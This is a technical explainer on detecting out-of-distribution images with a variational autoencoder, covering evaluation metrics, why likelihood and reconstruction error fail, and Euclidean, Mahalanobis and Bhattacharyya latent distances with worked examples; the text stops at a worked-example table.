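# Detecting out-of-distribution images by distance in a variational autoencoder's latent space

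## Background: what a VAE offers for spotting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs from a source or class that a model's training data did not cover. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) takes its examples from self-driving cars: an animal missing from the training images, such as a kangaroo; a known type of vehicle with an unfamiliar attachment, such as a large bullbar; and a familiar scene in new lighting or weather. An in-distribution image comes from the same source as the training data.

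Often nobody can collect examples of unfamiliar images in advance, so the detector has to learn from in-distribution images alone, usually without labels. It gives each new image a score that is higher the less the image resembles the training data, and rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold. In *q-Space Novelty Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Vasilev, Golkov and colleagues (2018) trained only on normal brain-scan data and then looked for multiple sclerosis lesions.

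A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A trained VAE can score how unfamiliar an image is in several ways. The two most obvious scores are the image's likelihood under the model and the error in rebuilding it. Both can fail badly, so researchers have also looked at where the image lands in the compressed space.

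### How to grade a score

Papers on OOD detection often report two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD image scores higher than a random in-distribution one. It is 1 for a score that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for random guessing. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, so lower is better.

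Suppose five in-distribution images score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five OOD images score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The OOD image has the higher score in 23 of the 25 pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution image (the exceptions are 5 and 6, which are both below 7), so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. For the FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the in-distribution images. With five images, that means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 7. The OOD images at 5 and 6 are also accepted, so the FPR95 is 2/5, or 0.40.

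The gap between the two measures can be much wider on real data. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained a plain autoencoder on handwritten eights and scored other digits by their reconstruction error. The AUROC was 0.778, which looks usable, but the FPR95 was 0.998, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of the eights also accepted 99.8% of the other digits.

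Neither number means much until one knows which images counted as OOD, and researchers set this up in three ways.

In the one-class-familiar design, the model trains on a single class and every other class is novel. Denouden and colleagues did this with MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, training a separate autoencoder for each digit. Reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 0.999 when the familiar digit was 1, but only 0.778 when it was 8.

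The one-class-novel design reverses this. For example, the model trains on nine digits and the tenth is novel. The familiar images then form several groups, and the novel digit may share strokes with more than one of them. Bouman and Heskes (2025) point out in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that there is no consensus on which digits, or how many, should count as normal, so MNIST results from different papers are often not comparable.

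Dataset-against-dataset tests use one whole collection for training and another for the OOD images. The usual pair is CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, photographs of house numbers. People can tell the two apart at a glance, so it is striking when a detector fails to. Success is harder to interpret because the collections also differ in contrast and texture, and a detector could rely on those differences alone.

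### One image through a VAE

Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A CIFAR-10 photograph $x$, for example, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. The encoder network maps it to a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent dimension $j$. Together these describe a Gaussian in latent space, with no correlation between dimensions. This Gaussian is the image's encoder distribution, written $q(z|x)$, and its centre $\mu$ is the encoder mean. A plain autoencoder maps each image to a single point instead of a distribution.

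In training, the next step draws a random point from that cloud,

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension. The decoder network maps $z$ to a probability distribution over pixel values, $p(x|z)$, whose mean serves as the rebuilt image. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image, commonly the sum of squared pixel differences, is the reconstruction error. At test time one can skip the random draw and decode the encoder mean, so that the same image always gets the same error.

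Training adjusts both networks to maximise the ELBO (evidence lower bound), a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the image:

$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The reconstruction term, on the left, is large when the decoder gives the original pixels high probability. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here it compares the encoder distribution with the prior $p(z)$, a standard Gaussian centred on the origin. For Gaussians it has a closed form:

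$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right).$$

A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 matches the prior and adds nothing to the sum, while one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 2.3.

The two terms conflict. Reconstruction works best when the clouds are small and far apart, because the decoder can't tell which image a point came from when clouds overlap. The KL term draws every cloud towards the same wide Gaussian at the origin. Without this term, as Vasilev and colleagues note, the model could give each image its own region of latent space, and an image's position there would mean little. If the KL term is too strong, some dimensions match the prior for every image and carry no information (collapsed dimensions).

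### The likelihood can rank images backwards

A VAE models the probability distribution of images, so the natural score for a new image is how improbable it is under the model. The exact likelihood requires an integral over all latent points, which nobody can compute in practice. Detectors instead negate the ELBO or a tighter estimate, so a higher score means a less probable image. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) support this approach in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showing that likelihood would be the best possible score if OOD data were spread uniformly over the input space.

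Real OOD images are not spread uniformly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained VAEs and two other kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10. All three kinds gave SVHN house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. In *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood*, Huang, He and Lui (2024) report an AUROC of 0.08 for the ELBO on this pair of datasets.

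An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the ELBO barely distinguishes the two collections. At 0.08, it separates them well but ranks them in the wrong order. In a randomly chosen pair of one photograph and one house number, the house number has the higher ELBO about 92% of the time. (Swapping the in-distribution and OOD scores in the toy example also gives an AUROC of 2/25, or 0.08.) Other VAEs do somewhat better but remain well below 0.5. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) reports 0.16 and 0.19 in two evaluations, and *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.25. When Xiao and colleagues varied beta, the weight on the KL term in training, from 0.1 to 10, the AUROC stayed between 0.15 and 0.20.

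Reversing the score, so that a high likelihood marks an image as unfamiliar, does not solve the problem, because the ordinary score is backwards for some datasets and correct for others. When Huang and colleagues swapped the datasets, so that SVHN was familiar and CIFAR-10 novel, the ordinary ELBO reached 0.99. The CIFAR-10 VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained ranked MNIST digits almost perfectly backwards (0.008) but ranked random noise perfectly (1.0). Reversal also helps little when the novel images resemble the familiar ones, because the ELBO barely separates them. It scored 0.54 against CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs from other classes.

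Why does this happen? Nalisnick and colleagues point to simple pixel statistics. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variance, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. One dimension is enough to see the effect. Fit a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ to the training data, then feed it other data with the same mean and variance $v$. The average log-density is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{v}{2s^2},$$

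which rises as $v$ falls. Data bunched near the centre get a higher density than the training data themselves. Nalisnick and colleagues derived their result for a restricted class of normalising flows (models that convert images into noise by an invertible transformation), so for VAEs it is an analogy and not a proof.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes how regions of high density can lie outside the typical set, the region that holds almost all of the probability. For example, a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions is densest at the origin, yet nearly all samples from it lie about 10 units away. An image can therefore have a high density under the model and still look nothing like a sample from it.

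Other explanations concern what goes into the likelihood. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021), give evidence that low-level features carry over from one dataset to another and dominate the estimate. The VAE in Xiao and colleagues' comparison needed an average of 4.12 bits per pixel value for CIFAR-10 and 3.63 for SVHN. Over 3,072 values, that gives SVHN's house numbers the higher likelihood by about 1,500 bits per image. Huang and colleagues add that the parts of the likelihood can cancel out. An image with familiar textures but unfamiliar content may get a high value from the decoder and a low one from the prior, making the total look ordinary.

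These accounts are compatible, but none is complete. In *Resultant*, Li and colleagues call the ultimate cause unresolved. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several kinds of repair: ratios of two likelihoods, agreement across several models, corrections for how complex an image is, tests of typicality, and likelihood regret, which measures how much refitting the encoder to a single image improves that image's likelihood. Most still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood.

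### A good reconstruction proves little

Reconstruction error can help detect unfamiliar images because a network that has learned to rebuild only familiar images should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. It often does, but *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, notes that expressive autoencoders sometimes rebuild OOD inputs with low error. The image literature has many examples. VAEs that Xiao and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, rebuilt handwritten digits surprisingly well, and their CIFAR-10 VAEs did the same for house numbers. A plain autoencoder that Denouden and colleagues trained on zeros rebuilt some other digits with less error than 48% or more of the test zeros.

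Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder reconstructs some inputs perfectly, however far they are from the training data. The encoder projects each input onto a flat surface through the data, and the decoder maps it back, so any input already on the surface comes back unchanged. For example, if the training points lie along the diagonal of a plane, between (1, 1) and (5, 5), then the point (1000, 1000) has a reconstruction error of zero.

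Non-linear networks can behave the same way, because networks with the common ReLU activation tend to become linear beyond the edge of the data. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with two latent dimensions on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then decoded a latent point outside the region that the training images occupied. The resulting image resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was only 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the training image with the lowest error.

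Bouman and Heskes searched for such an image, and whether they found one depended on the random seed and the choice of digits. They also used plain autoencoders, but the VAE objective does not rule the problem out. The KL term affects where the encoder puts training images and does not directly constrain how the decoder treats the rest of latent space.

### Where the image lands

In the linear example, the point (1000, 1000) has no reconstruction error, but its latent position is far from that of every training point. In general, a new input can differ from a training input both along the surface and perpendicular to it. Reconstruction error measures only how far the new input lies off the surface, while latent distance measures the separation along it. Denouden and colleagues similarly explain that their well-reconstructed digits lie close to the surface the autoencoder has learned, but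 far from where the training images fall on it.

A VAE suits this approach because its encoder gives each image both a position and a spread, and the KL term keeps the familiar images together in one region. The prior describes that region only roughly. When Li and colleagues plotted the latent space of their Fashion-MNIST VAE, the MNIST digits were well separated from the clothing images but much less clearly from random samples of the prior. This favours comparing a new image with the training images rather than with the prior. The gain could be large, since a detector from Huang and colleagues that combines latent information with reconstruction error reaches 0.99 on the dataset pair where the ELBO reached 0.08.

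Latent position can also fail to reveal an unfamiliar image. Bouman and Heskes trained another autoencoder on zeros and ones and found that it accurately reconstructed a blend of the two digits, whose latent position lay where the two classes meet. Neither reconstruction error nor distance to the nearest training image would identify this blend as unfamiliar. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) reports a broader failure, in which a VAE's latent log-likelihoods for MNIST and other datasets overlapped so much that detection was almost impossible. However, that experiment did not measure latent distance to individual training images, which might have separated the datasets better.

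## Measuring distance between latent points: Euclidean and Mahalanobis

The simplest latent scores ignore the spread of the encoder distribution and treat each image as a single point, its encoder mean $\mu$. A detector can measure the distance from this point to the centre of the training images or to the nearest individual training images. Euclidean distance weights all latent dimensions equally, while Mahalanobis distance weights them according to how much the training images vary.

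### The centre or the nearest neighbours

A centre-based detector reduces the training images to their average position:

1. Encode all $N$ training images, which gives the encoder means $\mu^{(1)}, \dots, \mu^{(N)}$.
2. Average them to get the centre, $m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu^{(i)}$, and discard the individual means.
3. Encode the new image to get its encoder mean $\mu$.
4. Use the distance from $\mu$ to $m$ as the score. In the Euclidean case this is $\sqrt{\sum_j (\mu_j - m_j)^2}$.

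A nearest-neighbour detector keeps the position of every training image:

1. Encode all $N$ training images and store their encoder means.
2. Encode the new image to get $\mu$.
3. Compute the distance from $\mu$ to each stored mean.
4. Sort the distances and use the smallest as the score, or the $k$-th smallest.

Vasilev and colleagues use the smallest squared Euclidean distance (squaring does not affect the ranking). With only one neighbour, a single atypical training image can make any image near it look familiar. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the $k$-th smallest distance instead, so an image needs $k$ training images nearby to get a low score. They tried ten values of $k$ from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), which scores separate locations within an image,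 averages the $k$ smallest distances.

The two procedures differ greatly in how much they store and compute. With 32 latent dimensions, the Euclidean centre is 32 numbers, and scoring a new image takes 32 squared differences once the encoder has run. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector stores 1.6 million numbers and computes 1.6 million squared differences per image. Denouden and colleagues consider a search through the training set impractical for many real applications, so they measure from the centre. *ReMaD* (2026), a method for adapting classifiers to new domains, raises the same objection for large datasets. Sun and colleagues reply that modern search software finds approximate neighbours in milliseconds, even among billions of images. The objection is weak for a VAE anyway, because 1.6 million numbers take up only about 6 megabytes.

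### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance treats a difference of one unit alike in every latent dimension. That is a poor measure of unfamiliarity if the training images spread widely along some dimensions and barely vary along others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring in standard deviations of the training encodings:

$$D_M(\mu) = \sqrt{(\mu - m)^\top S^{-1} (\mu - m)}.$$

Here $S$ is the covariance matrix of the encoder means,

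$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\mu^{(i)} - m\right)\left(\mu^{(i)} - m\right)^\top.$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix $S$ holds the variance of each dimension, and the other entries describe how pairs of dimensions vary together. In practice one inverts $S + \varepsilon I$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) includes this ridge term for numerical stability. Without it, a dimension that never varied would make the matrix impossible to invert.

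If the dimensions are uncorrelated, the formula simply divides each difference by that dimension's standard deviation before squaring and adding. Suppose the centre is at the origin and the two latent dimensions have variances 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5:

| Encoder mean | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 |

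Euclidean distance ranks (3, 0) as less familiar than (0, 1.5), and Mahalanobis distance reverses that ranking. If the training encodings are Gaussian, the Mahalanobis ranking is more reasonable, because about 13% of training images lie at least 3 units from the centre along the wide dimension, while only 0.3% lie at least 1.5 units from it along the narrow one.

Dividing by standard deviations is not enough if the dimensions are correlated. Suppose two dimensions each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so the training images form a narrow band along the diagonal. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 units from the centre, and dividing by the standard deviations leaves these distances unchanged. The Mahalanobis distance with the full covariance matrix is 2.1 for (2, 2) but 8.9 for (2, −2), because (2, −2) lies well off the band.

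Using the full covariance matrix means estimating more numbers. With 32 latent dimensions, the matrix has 528 distinct entries, in addition to the 32 coordinates of the centre. These take little memory or computation, but errors in estimating them can matter. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated Gaussian data with 2,000 dimensions and fitted the mean and covariance to 5,000 points. New points from the same distribution lay much further from the fitted centre than the training points did, and the distance did not separate them from outliers that had been moved 8 units away.

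For Gaussian data one can calculate the size of this effect. The squared distance of the training points averages exactly $d$, the number of dimensions, whereas for new points from the same distribution it averages

$$\frac{(N+1)\,d}{N-d-2}.$$

With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training points, new in-distribution points have squared Mahalanobis distances 67% larger than those of the training points. With 32 dimensions and 50,000 training points, the difference is less than 0.1%. A VAE's small latent space largely avoids this problem, which affects Mahalanobis distance on the features of large classifiers.

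### The prior or the training encodings as reference

A VAE seems to offer a way around the estimation. Training pulls the encoder distributions towards the prior, which has mean 0 and covariance $I$, so why not use those values for $m$ and $S$? The formula then becomes

$$D_M(\mu) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \mu_j^2},$$

the ordinary Euclidean distance from the origin. Saxena and Scheinker use this reference in their detector for a particle accelerator, though they also give the general form with a fitted mean and covariance.

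The trouble is that the KL term acts on whole encoder distributions, while the score uses only their centres, and the centres vary less. The law of total variance gives the difference. Pick a training image at random, then draw a point $z$ from its encoder distribution. Points drawn this way follow the aggregate encoder distribution, which is the average of the encoder distributions of all training images. Their variance in dimension $j$ is

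$$\mathrm{Var}(z_j) = \mathrm{Var}_x(\mu_j) + \mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_j^2],$$

where $x$ ranges over the training images. The term $\mathrm{Var}_x(\mu_j)$ comes from differences between the images' encoder means, and $\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_j^2]$ is the average spread around those means. Now suppose that training has succeeded completely and the aggregate encoder distribution matches the prior. Then $\mathrm{Var}(z_j) = 1$, so

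$$\mathrm{Var}_x(\mu_j) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_j^2].$$

Even in this ideal case, the variance of the encoder means in each dimension is one minus the average encoder variance. In a dimension that the VAE uses heavily, the average encoder variance might be 0.05, so the means have variance 0.95 and the prior approximates their distribution well. In a dimension that it uses only slightly, the average encoder variance might be 0.9, so the means have variance 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32.

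An image whose encoder mean is 1.5 in one of these dimensions and 0 in all the others has a distance of 1.5 relative to the prior, whichever dimension it is. Its distance relative to the training encodings is 1.54 if the dimension is the heavily used one, but 4.74 if it is the slightly used one, because hardly any training images lie that far out in that dimension.

The encoder's Gaussians have no correlation between dimensions, so any correlation in the aggregate distribution must come from their means. If the aggregate matches the prior, the dimensions are uncorrelated and the fitted covariance only rescales each one. In a real VAE the match is imperfect, so the fitted mean and covariance also correct for training means that are off-centre or correlated across dimensions.

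*A Generalised Linear Model Framework for β-Variational Autoencoders* (2020) reaches a consistent result by solving a simplified beta-VAE exactly. In that model, the encoder means of dimension $j$ have variance

$$1 - \frac{c}{\lambda_j} \quad \text{if } \lambda_j \ge c, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ measures how much the data vary in the direction that the dimension encodes, and the cut-off $c$ rises with beta. The encoder means have a variance of 0.9 in a dimension whose eigenvalue is ten times the cut-off, and 0.2 in one whose eigenvalue is 1.25 times the cut-off. A well-trained VAE should therefore produce unequal variances.

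### What inversion does to a collapsed dimension

Below the cut-off, the encoder means have zero variance and the dimension has collapsed. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) treats it as typical for a trained VAE to have both informative and collapsed dimensions, with a decoder that ignores the collapsed ones.

The means of a collapsed dimension still vary a little. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, trained 180 autoencoders of four types and put the standard deviation of a deeply collapsed dimension at about 0.0062. Its variance is therefore about 0.00004, which gives it a weight of about 26,000 when inverted. A dimension whose means have variance 0.95 gets a weight of about 1. If a new image differs from the centre by 0.05 in each dimension, the collapsed dimension adds 65 to its squared Mahalanobis distance and the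 other adds 0.003.

Collapsed dimensions also obscure differences in the other dimensions, even when an image's values in the collapsed ones are typical. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the training images averages $d$, or 1 per dimension, whether or not a dimension carries information. When Clapham and colleagues trained a beta-VAE with 128 latent dimensions on MNIST, all but about 11 collapsed. The roughly 117 collapsed dimensions would account for about 91% of the average squared distance.

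Including the inactive dimensions can make a novel image hard to detect. If the encodings are Gaussian, the squared distance of familiar images has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This is 4.7 for 11 dimensions and 16 for 128. A novel image that is four standard deviations out in one active dimension and ordinary in all the others has a squared distance about 15 above average. That is 3.2 standard deviations above average if the distance uses only the 11 active dimensions, but only 0.9 if it uses all 128, which is well within the normal range.

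One remedy is to drop the collapsed dimensions before computing the covariance. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) counts a dimension as active if its encoder means have a variance above 0.01. The cut-off hardly matters, because the variances of collapsed and active dimensions usually differ by orders of magnitude. Clapham and colleagues compared the 0.01 rule with an entropy-based criterion calibrated separately for each model, and the two disagreed on fewer than 1% of about 5,900 dimensions.

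A larger ridge term has a similar effect. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a collapsed dimension adds an average of 0.004 to the squared distance of a training image instead of 1, so all 117 together add less than 0.5. The contributions of active dimensions with variances near 1 barely change. With $\varepsilon = 0.000001$, the matrix is still invertible, but each collapsed dimension adds about 0.97. The size of the ridge therefore determines how much the collapsed dimensions count, even when the ridge is described only as a way to ensure numerical stability. Euclidean distance avoids this problem because differences of 0.0062 are too small to affect it, but it also gives little weight to dimensions that the VAE uses only slightly.

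Suppressing collapsed dimensions may not always be the right choice, because Clapham and colleagues found that they retain faint traces of the image. On smallNORB, a collection of photographs of toys, a simple classifier identified the object's category from the active dimensions of beta-VAEs 54.1% of the time. Adding the collapsed dimensions, rescaled to the same variance as the others, raised this to 60.5%, while adding random noise dimensions instead gave 53.4%. Inverting the covariance performs much the same rescaling, so it could in principle expose a novel image that the active dimensions miss. Running the detector with and without the collapsed dimensions is an easy way to test whether that gain outweighs the added noise.

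### When a single Gaussian fails

Mahalanobis distance to one centre assumes that the training encodings form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If the training images belong to several classes, their encodings may instead form separate clusters. Suppose two equally large clusters are centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both dimensions. The overall centre is the origin, where there are no training images. An image encoded there gets a score of 0, the lowest possible, while an image at the centre of either cluster gets 0.99.

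A curved cloud of encodings causes the same error. If the training encodings form a ring around the origin, the empty middle gets the lowest score. Saxena and Scheinker found a similar shape when they trained a VAE with two latent dimensions. Its latent space was so non-Gaussian that they judged Mahalanobis distance would be inaccurate, so they used three dimensions, which also gave better reconstructions.

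In a latent space with many dimensions, almost no samples from a Gaussian lie near its centre. An image encoded at the centre is therefore highly atypical, yet its distance score is 0. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes a similar problem in image classifiers, where plain black or single-colour images often escape detection because they produce small activations and hence small feature vectors. Using the distance to the nearest training point doesn't solve this. With 50,000 training points from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the origin is about 7 units from the nearest one, while a new point from the same Gaussian is typically nearly 11 units from its nearest neighbour. A detector can instead flag images whose distance from the centre is unusually small or unusually large. Flagging small distances isn't needed in two or three dimensions, because many training images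 lie near the centre.

For separate clusters, the usual remedy is to fit one Gaussian per class. If $m_c$ is the centre of class $c$, the score is the distance to the closest class,

$$\min_c \sqrt{(\mu - m_c)^\top S_w^{-1} (\mu - m_c)},$$

where the shared covariance $S_w$ averages the squared deviations of all training images from their own class centres. In the example with two clusters, the origin now scores 6, and a typical training image scores a little over 1. Without class labels, one can run a clustering algorithm on the encoder means and treat each cluster as a class.

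This class-wise form comes from work on classifiers. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied it to the internal features of trained image classifiers. The paper starts from a model in which each class is a Gaussian and all classes share one covariance. The class probabilities in that model have the same form as the output of a standard softmax classifier, so the classifier's features might follow such Gaussians too. Lee et al. also found that Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar images better than Euclidean distance to the class centres.

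The argument makes it plausible that the features are Gaussian but does not prove it, and later tests found evidence against it. Sun and colleagues tested classifier features for normality and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. Müller and Hein found that in several strong models the features had much heavier tails than a Gaussian and the classes did not share a covariance. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distances reduced both problems and consistently improved detection across 44 models.

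Other methods adjust the class-wise distance with a second term. Müller and Hein describe an earlier variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, which also fits one Gaussian to all the training data and subtracts the distance to it from the class-wise distance. *MahaVar* (2026) adds a term for how much an image's distances to the different classes vary, because an in-distribution image tends to be much closer to one class than to the others, while an OOD image shows less of this difference.

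Scaling encoder means to length 1 does not carry over well to a VAE, because it would make the points (1, 1) and (10, 10) identical and discard the distance from the origin, which the KL term keeps small for familiar images. The basic class-wise score can still be used. Grazioli, Machart and colleagues (2022), in *Attentive Variational Information Bottleneck for TCR–peptide interaction prediction*, computed it from the encoder means of a variational encoder, with one centre for pairs of molecules that bind and another for pairs that do not. Their inputs were amino-acid sequences, and they trained their network to predict a label instead of reconstructing its input, but the computation would be the same for images.

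If the clusters have very different shapes, each can have its own covariance. Mahalanobis distance alone is then misleading, because it ignores how thinly a wide Gaussian spreads its probability. In ten dimensions, a Gaussian with standard deviation 5 has a density at its centre ten billion times lower than one with standard deviation 0.5, yet both centres have a distance of 0. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) therefore uses the full log-likelihood when covariances differ, which amounts to minimising

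$$(\mu - m_c)^\top S_c^{-1} (\mu - m_c) + \log \det S_c$$

over the classes, where $S_c$ is the covariance of class $c$.

Separate covariances also need more data. If a class has fewer images than latent dimensions, its covariance matrix cannot be inverted without a ridge, and if it has only a few times as many, the estimate is poor. With 128 dimensions and the 500 training images that CIFAR-100 has per class, new Gaussian points would be expected to have squared distances 35% larger than those of the training images. Estimating one shared covariance from all 50,000 images avoids most of this error. Maciejewski and colleagues compared separate, shared and diagonal covariances with Euclidean distance on classifier features, and none was best on every dataset.

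Nearest neighbours need no assumption about the shape of the cloud, so they handle rings and irregular clusters without labels. They can also use Mahalanobis scaling. Factor the covariance as $S + \varepsilon I = LL^\top$ and replace every encoder mean, old and new, by

$$w = L^{-1}(\mu - m).$$

Euclidean distance between these transformed points equals Mahalanobis distance between the originals, so software that searches by Euclidean distance still works. The transformation magnifies collapsed dimensions, as the centre-based score does, so the same precautions apply. For a VAE trained on several classes, it is usually better to factor the within-class covariance $S_w$. The overall covariance includes the gaps between classes, so using it would shrink the directions that separate them.

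## Comparing whole encoder distributions: Bhattacharyya distance

The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent dimension, but distances between encoder means ignore the standard deviation, which describes how precisely the encoder places the image. If two images have means 0.5 apart in one dimension and standard deviations of 0.05, their encoder distributions barely overlap. If the standard deviations are 1, the same gap is small compared with the random noise that training adds to each encoding. Vasilev and colleagues therefore proposed a second nearest-neighbour score, alongside the Euclidean one, that compares whole encoder distributions by Bhattacharyya distance.

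### Overlap as a distance

The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ overlap:

$$C(p,q) = \int \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,dz.$$

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no overlap at all. The Bhattacharyya distance is its negative logarithm,

$$D_B(p,q) = -\ln C(p,q),$$

which runs from 0 to infinity. The coefficient also limits how well anyone could tell the two distributions apart, as Nielsen and Boltz (2010) note in *The Burbea-Rao and Bhattacharyya centroids*. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two encoder distributions a latent point comes from. The best possible guess about its origin is then wrong at most $C/2$ of the time, which is 30% for a coefficient of 0.6 and 0.5% for a coefficient of 0.01.

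Bhattacharyya distance is not a metric, because it breaks the triangle inequality. The distance between two distributions can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. For example, if three one-dimensional Gaussians have standard deviation 0.5 and means 0, 1 and 2, the formula derived below gives a distance of 0.5 between neighbours but 2 between the outer two.

This does no harm when ranking images, because the detector only compares each new image's smallest distance to any training image and never adds distances along a path. Squared Euclidean distance also breaks the triangle inequality, and it ranks images exactly as Euclidean distance does.

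The inequality does matter for some fast search methods, which use it to skip groups of distant points. Those methods can use Hellinger distance instead, which is a metric:

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{1 - C(p,q)} = \sqrt{1 - e^{-D_B(p,q)}}.$$

Hellinger distance rises whenever Bhattacharyya distance does, so in principle both give the same ranking. But Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, and in single-precision arithmetic it rounds to exactly 1 when Bhattacharyya distance is above about 17. Sums over many latent dimensions easily exceed 17, so Bhattacharyya distance is safer to store.

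### The formula for encoder distributions

For Gaussians the integral has an exact solution. In a single latent dimension, let the means be $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Then

$$\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_1\sigma_2}} \exp\left(-\frac{(z-\mu_1)^2}{4\sigma_1^2} - \frac{(z-\mu_2)^2}{4\sigma_2^2}\right).$$

Completing the square splits the exponent into a part that depends on $z$ and a part that does not:

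$$-\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{4\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2}(z-m)^2 - \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)},$$

where $m$ is a point between the two means. The part with $z$ is an ordinary Gaussian curve, and its integral is $2\sigma_1\sigma_2\sqrt{\pi/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}$. Multiplying by the constant in front gives

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right).$$

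The encoder's Gaussians have no correlation between dimensions, so each density is a product over dimensions and the integral splits into one factor per dimension. The coefficients multiply, which means that the distances add:

$$D_B = \sum_j \left[\frac{(\mu_{1j}-\mu_{2j})^2}{4(\sigma_{1j}^2+\sigma_{2j}^2)} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_{1j}^2+\sigma_{2j}^2}{2\sigma_{1j}\sigma_{2j}}\right].$$

The mean term, with the squared difference, measures the gap between the centres relative to the spread of the two distributions. The spread term, with the logarithm, depends only on the ratio of the standard deviations and is zero when they are equal. It grows slowly, from 0.11 for a ratio of 2 to 0.48 for 5 and 0.81 for 10.

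Encoders that model correlations need the formula for full covariance matrices. The table in Nielsen and Boltz omits a square root from this formula, although their main text includes it. Checking that a distribution has distance 0 from itself reveals the error. With the misprint, a 32-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 in every dimension would be about 22 away from itself. *Cumulant-free closed-form formulas for some common (dis)similarities between densities* (2020) gives a correct version of the coefficient.

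### A worked example

Consider a VAE with one latent dimension and a test image with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. There are two training images, A and B:

| Training image | Mean | Standard deviation | Euclidean distance | Mean term | Spread term | Bhattacharyya distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 / 2 = 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | ½ ln 2.6 = 0.48 | 0.48 |

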